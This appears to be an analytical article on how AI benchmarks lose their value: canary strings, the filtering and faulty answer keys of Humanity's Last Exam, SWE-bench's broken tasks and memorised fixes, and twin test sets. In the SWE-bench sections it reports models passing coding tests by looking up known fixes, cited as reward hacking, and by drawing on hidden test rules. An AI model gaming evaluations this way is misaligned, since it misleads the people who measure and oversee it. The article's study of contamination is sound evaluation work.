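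Few of these methods come with a record of how often they raise false alarms. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) compares indicators without such a record to "weather lore". Its researchers prevented an ability from developing in 18 training runs, for example by withholding data, and their forecasting method raised no false alarms. This is encouraging, but with only 18 runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15 percent.

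### The canary string

None of these measures is reliable if the model has already seen the answers. The BIG-bench task files therefore contain a *canary string*, a long, unique sequence of characters. Developers were supposed to search their training data for the string and remove any document that contained it. Other benchmarks adopted the idea, and many included the BIG-bench string in their own files.

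The canary string has not reliably kept BIG-bench out of training data. OpenAI found that parts of the benchmark had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and left it out of its results. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes a test in which an early version of GPT-4 perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four of 19 tasks. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, the string itself has appeared in the output of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, more recently, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

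A model that can recite the canary string has not necessarily been trained on the tests, because people also include the string in blog posts about AI evaluation. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* therefore goes too far in inferring from the string that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmarks. Google filters by searching for the benchmark questions themselves rather than the string. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini argued that this is the stronger method, since it also catches copies that lack the string. But it misses any benchmark that nobody at Google has thought to look for. Using both filters would be sensible, and the commenter agreed.

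Both filters also depend on the developer's cooperation. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a Gemini model on confidential questions, using cryptography to keep the questions from the company.

### Tasks written by a program

A tester can have a program write new questions for each test instead of hiding the questions. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) did this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* for counting words, evaluating logical formulas, solving arithmetic stories and planning trips. Each program has settings that make a task longer without making any single step harder. In one task, the model has to say which of four combinations of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The setting is the formula's depth, meaning how many layers of brackets it can have.

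| Depth of formula | o1 | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 98% | 68% | 97% |
| 8 | 80% | 78% | 45% | 28% |
| 12 | 43% | 38% | 35% | 38% |

Guessing would score 25 percent. Three of these models would have saturated a fixed test at depth 4, and all four would have looked about equally bad on one at depth 12. The two reasoning models, o1 and R1, were clearly much better than the others only at depth 8. With about 20 formulas per setting, differences of a few points mean little.

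Malek and colleagues attribute many of the failures to small errors that accumulate over a long task, as in the ten-step example. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes about half of all 13-step tasks, and at 99 percent it completes about half of all 69-step tasks. Because the task length is adjustable, a tester can track steady progress by finding the length at which each model fails half the time. A test of fixed length would show scores of zero for a long time and then a jump.

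The study's title suggests a worse failure than its results show. o1 counted up to six different words almost perfectly in passages of ordinary length. Its accuracy fell below 40 percent only in much longer passages, where people would make mistakes too.

The same study has better evidence of a peculiar weakness. The researchers took 97 well-known puzzles and rewrote them by hand to make them trivial. In one puzzle, when two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether they can all end up the same colour. With 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, the answer is no, and proving it takes some mathematics. If the number of purple chameleons is changed to 15, the answer is yes, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

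Every model did worse on the easy versions of the puzzles. OpenAI's o3 fell from 87.6 to 74.2 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 79.4 to 17.5. When the researchers changed the setting of 64 of the easy puzzles, for example from chameleons to football fans, all the models improved. The models had evidently memorised the famous versions, as with the altered surgeon riddle on Hacker News.

New questions prevent this kind of memorisation, but a developer can still fit a model to the tasks by using a similar program to produce unlimited practice material. *ReSyn* (2026) trained a small model on generated tasks, and its accuracy on BBEH rose by about 27 percent in relative terms, to 14.29 percent. The practice tasks did not come from BBEH, so at least some of the skill carried over.

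Generated tasks are also limited to questions that a program can answer. A program can count words and evaluate formulas, but it cannot determine which cartoon caption is funniest. BBEH tests models on this using human judgements of real captions, and in 2025 no model scored above 23 percent.

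## Humanity's Last Exam and the effect of keeping only what models miss

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 academic questions, was filtered one question at a time, whereas Kazemi and colleagues revised BBEH a whole task at a time. HLE excluded almost every submitted question that a leading model could answer. This guaranteed low scores at first, but it also made those scores harder to interpret and let in a surprising number of questions with wrong answers in the answer key.

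The Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, organised the exam with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. According to Wikipedia's entry *Humanity's Last Exam*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, got the idea from a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought tests such as MMLU were too easy.

### Building the exam

In September 2024 the organisers publicly asked experts for questions. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could be a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people contributed. Each question had to have a short answer that a program could check and a quick web search would not find. One asks for a translation of the Palmyrene script on a Roman tombstone, and another asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. About 41 percent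 of the questions are in mathematics.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Nature version of the organisers' paper, describes how they selected questions. Before submitting a question, a contributor had to try it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Questions without an image also went to two other versions of o1. Every model had to fail a question that called for a written answer. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, because that might have been a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

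Reviewers with graduate degrees then commented on the questions, contributors revised them, and the organisers and a second group of experts approved the best. Scale AI reported a final set of 3,000 at the launch in January 2025. The organisers then paid readers to report errors, and removed questions that people could easily look up and that models could answer only with a search engine. These checks reduced the set to 2,500. The organisers also kept a private set, because a model that does much better on the published questions than on the private ones has probably been fitted to the published ones.

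*Humanity's Last Exam* described its benchmark as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind" in the abstract of its January 2025 version. The *Nature* version leaves out the word "final".

### From 8 percent to 74

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report that o1 scored 8.0 percent, the highest score on the full set among the models they tested when the exam launched. In November 2026, the table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed a score of 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

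| Model | Used to filter the questions? | Tools? | Score on HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | no | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | no | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | no | 4.6% |
| o1 | yes | no | 8.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | no | no | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | no | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | no | no | 25.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | no | no | 56.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | no | yes | 64.7% |
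| Claude Fable 5.2 | no | yes | 74.2% |

The first and last of these results come from different conditions. o1 answered from memory and reasoning alone, while Fable 5.2 had tools and ran at its highest effort setting. However, Anthropic left on Fable's safeguards, which pass many biology questions to a weaker model and may have lowered its score by a few points.

Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, gained about eight points when it had web search and could run code, according to a summary of Anthropic's tests titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. If tools helped Fable 5.2 by a similar amount, they explain only a small part of the 66-point rise since o1.

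With web search, a model may also find the answers online, because the exam's questions and answers are public. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam. Another model reviewed the records of each run, and Anthropic marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had taken it from such a site. These steps address answers found during the test, but not any answers already in the training data. A score on the private set would help show how much contamination there was, but Anthropic's table doesn't include one.

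### What the filter does to a score

HLE is a clear case of adversarial filtering, and a small example shows how the method biases scores. Suppose that a model can never answer 500 of 1,000 questions, and answers each of the other 500 correctly half the time. Its average over all of them is 25 percent. We ask it every question once and keep only those it misses, which are the 500 impossible ones and about 250 of the others. At selection, its score on these 750 questions is zero by definition. When we ask them again, it gets about half of the 250 right:

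(250 × 0.5) / 750 ≈ 17%

The model has not improved. The rise comes from the selection, as it can when someone reruns a list of old failures.

HLE's organisers avoided most of this selection effect by retesting the models they had used as filters on the finished exam. The 8 percent for o1 therefore comes from a second attempt, so later gains are not simply a rebound from zero. In the Nature paper, they also warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

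Comparisons between models are still unfair. Suppose a second model is exactly as good as the first, with 500 questions it can never answer and 500 it answers correctly half the time, but its weak spots are unrelated to the first model's. It can sometimes answer about half of the 750 questions we kept, or 375. It gets half of these right and scores 25 percent, compared with 17 percent for the model we used as the filter. If the two models had the same weak spots, both would score 17 percent, so the size of the unfairness depends on how much their weak spots differ.

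Stricter filtering reduces the rebound but makes the comparison worse. If we ask the first model each question four times and keep only those it misses every time, about 531 remain. On a fifth try, the first model scores about 3 percent on these, while the second model still scores 25 percent.

This kind of selection bias may have affected scores on HLE. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a filter model, scored 4.1 percent, and the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 7.8. Some of that gain could have appeared even if the newer model had been no better, because the organisers had not chosen the questions to defeat it. DeepSeek R1, which was not a filter model either, scored 8.5 percent on the questions without images. That is slightly more than o1 scored on the whole exam, but it does not show that R1 was the better model. The bias is too small to matter much for scores of 25 or 57 percent.

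Filtering also makes the models used as filters look more overconfident than they are. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 80 percent confidence and gets 80 of them right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. If we remove the 80 questions it answered correctly, it will seem to have been 80 percent sure of 20 answers that were all wrong. The organisers asked the models how confident they were in each answer and found them badly overconfident. On the paper's measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, the four filter models in the table scored between 83 and 89 percent, and every other model the organisers tested scored 75 or less. The other models were also mostly newer, so filtering probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

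### An older argument

Researchers had argued about this method years before HLE. For Adversarial NLI, a 2020 test of language understanding, Yixin Nie and colleagues asked people to read a passage and write a statement about it that a model would misjudge. The model had to decide whether the statement followed from the passage, contradicted it or did neither. Other people checked the examples, and the team ran three rounds with increasingly strong models. In 2021, Douwe Kiela and colleagues presented Dynabench, a website where people could keep trying to fool current models on several such tasks. They hoped that a test that changed with the models would not become saturated.

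Samuel Bowman and George Dahl objected in 2021 that keeping only the questions a current model misses guarantees low scores but obscures the abilities researchers want to measure. The test no longer covers the whole skill, because it leaves out the questions that the model can answer. A new model can also do well on the test by making different mistakes from the model used to filter the questions, even if it makes no fewer overall.

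They were right that such a score reveals little about a model's overall ability. Only about one in five of the 70,000 attempts to write an HLE question stumped the models, presumably because at least one model could answer most of the others. An 8 percent score on the remainder is therefore a poor estimate of how much graduate-level material o1 knew. But a test meant to give early warning needs questions that current models can't answer, and filtering is an easy way to find them. Quoting the score as a measure of a model's general expertise is misleading.

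### Wrong answers in the key

FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using its own literature-searching agent and independent experts, and published the results in July 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about 50 percent. The remaining 20 percent depended on interpretation.

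One question in the exam asks which noble gas made up the smallest share of terrestrial matter in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element that physicists first made that year, producing a few atoms at most. In the Hacker News thread *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, Metacelsus gave this question as an example of contributors aiming for "gotchas" instead of deep questions. The answer is also doubtful, since theorists expect oganesson to be a solid at room temperature.

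Filtering for failures gathers errors like these. When the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer fails the check, so the question passes. A sound question passes only if it is hard. Suppose that 3 percent of the 70,000 attempts, or 2,100, had a wrong key, and that all of them got past the models. They would make up 16 percent of the 13,000 survivors:

2,100 / 13,000 ≈ 16%

The true starting rate is unknown, and some attempts were probably new versions of the same question. But the calculation shows that a small rate of honest mistakes can cause a serious problem. Better filter models would make the problem worse, because they would remove more of the sound questions and none of the broken ones. If only 7,000 questions had survived, the same 2,100 errors would have been 30 percent of the total.

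Expert review should have caught many of these errors, but reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check fully that the answer was correct, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The organisers say the same in the Nature paper, and add that many questions were too specialised for reviewers to verify. The prizes didn't help either, because a contributor who had made a mistake saw every model fail and had good reason to think the question was excellent.

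The organisers dispute the size of the problem. They had students from leading American universities solve two samples of 200 questions, and discussed each apparent error with the question's author. After the first sample, they fixed the errors they had found. They estimate that experts would disagree with 15.4 percent of the answers in the public set. For biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18 percent in a review with several experts per question. Counting a question as disputed if even one expert dissented would have raised that to 25 percent, close to FutureHouse's result.

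They also argue that outsiders misjudged some questions. Contributors drew on their own experiments, so the answers may not be in any paper. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, but critics looked for a source that proved the answer.

This explains much of the gap between the two estimates, and a disputed answer is not always wrong. But 18 percent is still a lot. Unpublished experiments are also a poor defence of an answer, because nobody else can check whether it is correct.

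In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left the other 689 unsettled. The repairs also dealt with unclear wording, missing assumptions and faults in the worked solutions, and the team left a question unsettled when they lacked the right expertise, so a repaired or unsettled question did not necessarily have a wrong answer. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

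All the researchers work for Alibaba, which develops models, and they used models' answers as one source of evidence about which questions were faulty. Human experts made the final decisions, but the repairs may still favour answers that models tend to give.

Errors in the answer key also limit the score a model can reach by answering correctly. If the key were wrong for about 15 percent of the questions, a perfect model would score about 85 percent, and Fable 5.2's 74.2 percent would be about 11 points below the maximum instead of 26. A score well above 85 percent would be suspicious, because the easiest way to match a wrong answer is to have seen it. Faulty tests have caused similar problems for coding benchmarks.

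### HLE-Diamond

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its overall ranking (*Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*).

| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | All questions |
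|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

Claude Fable 5.1 came third with 60 percent. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 37 percent, trailing by much more than it did on most of the firm's other tests.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model answers every question once, without tools. That partly explains why the knowledge questions are harder, since a model must have learned any obscure fact it can't look up. It also means these scores don't continue the earlier series. GPT-6 Astra got 57.2 percent on the original exam with tools, according to Anthropic, and did better on HLE-Diamond without them. Fable 5.1 fell from 65.6 to 60 percent. Different testers ran the two exams, so it isn't clear which set is easier.

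HLE-Diamond is public, so contamination is still possible. Refining the set also doesn't undo the original filtering, although this matters less now that nobody compares new models with GPT-4o or o1.

A less drastic way to keep a test hard is to drop only the questions that every leading model solves. From a set of 70 research-level physics questions called CritPt v2, Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had all solved in every one of five attempts, since those questions could not separate the models. Questions that some models solved and others missed stayed in, so none of the seven started with a score of zero. Scores on the remaining 40 questions are still lower than they would be on the whole set. GPT-6 Astra's 72 percent would become 84 percent if it also solved the 30 dropped questions.

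### What the exam warned of

HLE gave fairly good warning of one ability, answering closed questions at the level of a specialist. Its scores passed 20 percent well before they passed 50, which gave observers time to notice, whereas most of the rise in Winograd schema scores came within a few months. Phan and colleagues also said in 2025 that models could plausibly exceed 50 percent by the end of that year. This forecast was more useful than the low scores alone, because readers could easily have taken 8 percent to mean that expert-level answers were far away.

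Scores on the exam reveal little about how models handle simpler questions, because the filter removed them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently over repeated attempts and four similar prompts. The researchers chose prompts partly because a failure would be surprising, so the set probably overstates how often models fail at easy things. The results still show that models that do well on specialist questions can be unreliable on ordinary ones.

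HLE was never meant to test research. Every question has a known answer, and somebody else has already decided that it is worth asking. The organisers wrote in the Nature paper that a high score would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own. Results on the Remote Labor Index, a test of whether AI can do remote-work projects, support their caution about drawing wider conclusions. Anthropic gives scores on both tests for four models:

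| Model | HLE, with tools | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% |

The first three models differ by up to ten points on HLE but are about equally good at the projects. Fable 5.2 then more than doubled Fable 5.1's score on the projects while gaining less than nine points on HLE. Someone who used HLE to track progress in practical work would have overestimated the differences between the first three models and underestimated Fable 5.2's improvement. Unsolved problems are a more direct test of research ability than HLE.

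## SWE-bench and the cost of a fixed public test

SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks published in October 2023, grades a model by running its code, whereas Humanity's Last Exam compares the model's answer with a key. Almost every model failed SWE-bench at first, so developers competed to raise their scores. By early 2026 OpenAI had stopped using the best-known version, which it had created.

### A bug report, a patch and hidden tests

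Each task comes from a real repair to a project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. One involves Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. According to the bug report, Django's login function queried the database even when there was no username to look up. A programmer fixed this by making the function stop early if the username or password was missing.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turns such repairs into tasks by starting from the code as it was before each fix. The model gets that code and the bug report, and has to write a *patch*, a list of lines to add, remove or change. Software then applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. At least one of these tests fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. The others, typically about 50, check that the patch has not broken anything that used to work. The model solves the task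 only if every test passes.

Programmers who fix a bug often add tests for it, so the researchers could collect tasks automatically. They started with about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 popular Python projects. They kept accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and altered the tests, then ran the tests before and after each fix, which left 2,294 tasks. The projects averaged 438,000 lines of code, and the average fix changed 33 lines.

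Claude 2 did best in the first results, solving 1.96 percent of the tasks. The test setup limited this score, because the models could not explore the code or run anything. A simple search program chose which files to show them, and in almost half of the tasks it found none of the right files within a 27,000-token limit. When the researchers supplied the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.8 percent. When they also cut out everything except the code around the fix, it solved 5.9 percent. Even with this help, it still failed about 94 percent of the tasks.

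Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, liked SWE-bench because AI did so badly on it. When he wrote, the best entry solved 12.5 percent of the tasks. He argued that most benchmarks encouraged developers to polish skills that models already had, such as recalling facts, and that a good benchmark tests something AI can't yet do as well as people. He compared such a benchmark to a unit test, a small check that fails until a programmer writes the missing code. This is a good argument for choosing tasks that AI fails, but it doesn't address what happens to the score after developers have worked on the same tasks for two years.

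### SWE-bench Verified

Flaws in the tasks caused some of the early failures. Programmers had written the tests to check one particular fix, so some tests rejected other correct fixes. Some bug reports were also too vague. In 2024 OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers independently reviewing each one. *RealSWE* (2026) reports that 93 developers took part. They kept 500 tasks, which OpenAI released that August as SWE-bench Verified.

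Developers soon quoted their Verified scores whenever they released a model. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) says that the scores also appeared in sales presentations and companies' plans for adopting AI. The best score reached 74.9 percent by the summer of 2025 but rose only to 80.9 percent over the next six months.

The rise from 2 percent overstates how much the models themselves improved. Verified left out many broken tasks, and newer harnesses let a model search the project, run code and try again. Test conditions can change even when the tasks stay the same. Epoch AI notes in *SWE-bench Verified*, its independent set of results, that it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026.

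### OpenAI's audit

When progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It ran its o3 model 64 times and picked out 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent) had serious faults.

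In 49 tasks, the tests were too strict. The tests for one task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, require a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report never mentions that name, so a model that fixes the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the model had not been asked to do. One of these is based on a change to SymPy, a mathematics package, that fixed three bugs. The bug report describes only one, but the tests check all three.

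The 59.4 percent applies only to the tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16 percent of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84 percent, and the leading score of 80.9 percent would have been only about 3 points below it.

The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find the opposite fault, tests so weak that they accept a wrong patch. *SWE-ABS* (2026) generated plausible but incorrect patches that passed the existing tests, then added tests to catch them. The researchers strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks, and the scores of the five leading agents fell by an average of 14.6 points. Some of the new tests may be too strict, although the method includes a step to prevent this. An audit of only one fault can't establish the true score, because overly strict tests lower scores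 and weak tests raise them.

### Models that remembered the fix

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the bug report did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

To check for memorisation more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's number, description, fix and tests, and allowed it 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details. A judge model rated the replies, and a second judge model checked, in the strongest cases, that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI's staff then read the examples that the company published.

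All three models had memorized some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 was given part of the bug report's title and reproduced the Django login fix, including the check for a missing password, which the hint did not mention. Opus 4.5 reproduced, word for word, a programmer's comment from another fix. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's number.

These examples show that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI did not say how many tasks each model could recall, and Ganhotra criticises it for not publishing its verdicts on individual tasks.

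In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both. Human experts revealed each task to a model a little at a time and checked whether it produced correct details they had not yet shown it. Every model tested recalled something specific about more than 65 percent of the tasks, and part of the fix or the tests for more than 18 percent.

The researchers then disguised the projects without changing what the code did. Their software renamed files and functions consistently, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It also reworded the bug report, reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug. Scores fell, mostly because of the renaming. GPT-5.1 dropped from 44.6 to 36.2 percent, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 72.8 to 66.8. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, 14.4 points, but the team tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest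 signs of memorisation.

The disguise might have made the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 19 of them with or without the disguise. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the disguise doesn't add difficulty. GPT-5.4-mini had lost about a quarter of its successes on Verified, and a similar loss here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

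The disguise also removed some useful knowledge. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same patch, because it no longer recognised the names. Knowing those names would also help it with a new Django bug, so the drops are not entirely due to fitting.

### The successors

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken.

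The engineers' labels give reason to doubt the 80.3 percent score. They named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and weak tests make a task easier to pass. That leaves about a quarter of all tasks with faults that could make a correct solution fail. A model that solved everything else would score about 75 percent, so the best model must have passed some tasks whose tests required more than the instructions said. It may have inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code or remembered them. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent on Pro when it could no longer look up known fixes.

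OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. Epoch AI describes one such benchmark, DeepSWE, whose makers wrote 113 tasks from scratch, with graders that check what a program does, not how. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses private code licensed from companies. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) tests refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does.

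*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) is the most careful attempt to avoid the earlier faults. Practising engineers wrote 100 tasks, and Pigott withheld 76 of them. Each grader had to give the engineer's own solution full marks and the untouched code zero. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader also had to correctly classify alternative, lazy or deliberately deceptive patches.

| Test | Tasks | High score reported in 2026 | A weakness |
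|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (public part) | 731 | 87.1% (Claude Opus 4.8) | About 30% of tasks are broken |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 83.8% (Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 89 tasks) | Scores drop when testers alter the tasks |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 100 | 67.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) | Pigott selected tasks that current models found hard |
| SWE-Bench ProMax | Refactoring only | 41.2% | Covers one kind of work |
| Real-SWE | 10 | 38.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) | Very few tasks |

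These scores are not comparable. ExpertCrowd-SWE, for example, gives partial credit. On 80 of its tasks, no model earned full marks in all five runs.

### Newly written twins

Withholding tasks makes a new test harder to fit, but it doesn't show how much fitting had raised scores on the old one. A *newly written twin*, a set of tasks that matches the old set in kind and difficulty, can show this. If the match is good, any drop in a model's score from the old set to the twin measures fitting directly.

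The best-known twin of a public test is GSM1k, which Scale AI made to match GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one GSM8K problem, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the solver has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. By 2024 the best models scored over 95 percent on GSM8K.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team matched the two sets. Workers saw three old problems and wrote new ones with a similar number of steps, without help from AI. Other workers solved the new problems, and the team discarded any for which their answer differed from the writer's. It also dropped some problems so that the answers in both sets were of similar size. The team kept the remaining 1,205 of the 2,108 problems private.

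The new problems matched the old ones well. People asked to pick out one new problem from among four old ones succeeded 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, which predates GSM8K, also did about equally well on both sets.

The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on GSM1k. Microsoft's Phi models and models from the French company Mistral scored lower on it at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Even the overfitted models had learned some arithmetic, since Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

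Zhang and colleagues suspect that the leading models had learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and that the company is unlikely to have kept the test out of the training data for that model alone. Their explanation is plausible, but it also means a twin can't prove that a strong model's training data was clean, because a model that can solve 95 percent of new problems has at most 5 points to gain from memorising the old ones.

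A drop can also have other causes. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that the new set may be harder in some way that nobody matched. For GSM1k this is unlikely, because people found the new problems slightly easier. In general, testers can correct for a difference in difficulty with models that never saw the old test:

fitting ≈ (old score − twin score) − (the same difference for unexposed models)

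This is the same kind of subtraction that Castillo used for the pelicans.

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent example, although a model rather than people wrote the new problems. GPT-5 turned each old problem into a small program that chooses new numbers and names and calculates the answer. Given the original numbers, the program had to produce the original answer. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, the average score of 16 models fell from 84.5 percent on the original problems to 70.3 percent on the new ones, and every model did worse.

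As controls, Cheng and colleagues also tested models on new versions of GSM8K, a famous but easy benchmark, and Beyond-AIME, which is hard but less widely used. Scores did not fall on either, so neither rewriting nor difficulty alone explains the drop. The drop was about half as large on the 2025 AIME, which had been public for less time. Some models failed because they reused a step from the original solution that did not work with the new numbers. Still, 70 percent on new contest problems is a high score, and most of the models' ability was real.

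MaxxBench is a looser equivalent for coding. Its makers changed 89 of the DeepSWE tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the tests to match. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8 percent on the original tasks to 68.0 percent on the changed ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent. These drops are weaker evidence than VeRA's, because the changes may have made the tasks harder and the comparison included no model known to be unfamiliar with the originals.

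*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, another set of tasks for coding agents. On 9 of 63 tasks, the model stated rules while working that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. Some of these could be good guesses. For example, one task asked for four-part harmony, and when asked to list its instructions, the model gave the four vocal ranges in the hidden tests, which any music textbook might contain. In an earlier study, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict a hidden rule, and the model kept following the old rule, which is harder to explain as a guess.

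### Real gains and inflated scores

Coding models have improved greatly since 2023, and fitting to the test can explain only part of the improvement. Claude 2 solved 2 percent of tasks whose fixes averaged 33 lines. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 percent on Pigott's mostly withheld tasks, where the engineers' solutions changed a median of 471 lines. Kimi K3.1 Pro still solved two thirds of the altered DeepSWE tasks.

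SWE-bench's contribution to this is harder to determine. Jimenez and colleagues released 19,000 more tasks, from other projects, for developers to train on. Tests that score a patch automatically can also reward a model during training, so the benchmark showed developers a practical way to improve their models. But models also became much better at mathematics and other subjects in these years, and they would probably have improved at coding without the benchmark.

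A score can become inflated without any cheating. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that when many developers try to raise the same score, they select methods that suit that test. More direct contamination is also common in some models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four *base models*, which have had only their initial training on text, by letting them continue writing after they had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same tests, with their answers. Marking all of these questions wrong lowered its average over 20 tests from 85.2 to 68.6 percent and moved it from first place to last. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. The penalty is too harsh, since a model could have solved some of those questions anyway, but it shows which scores might depend on memorisation.

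The easiest way to separate real gains from fitting to the test is to compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training. Jimenez and colleagues split their tasks at the start of 2023 and found little difference for most models, but scores at the time were so low that a difference would have been hard to see. A twin test with good controls takes more work but gives better evidence, because it also accounts for differences in difficulty.

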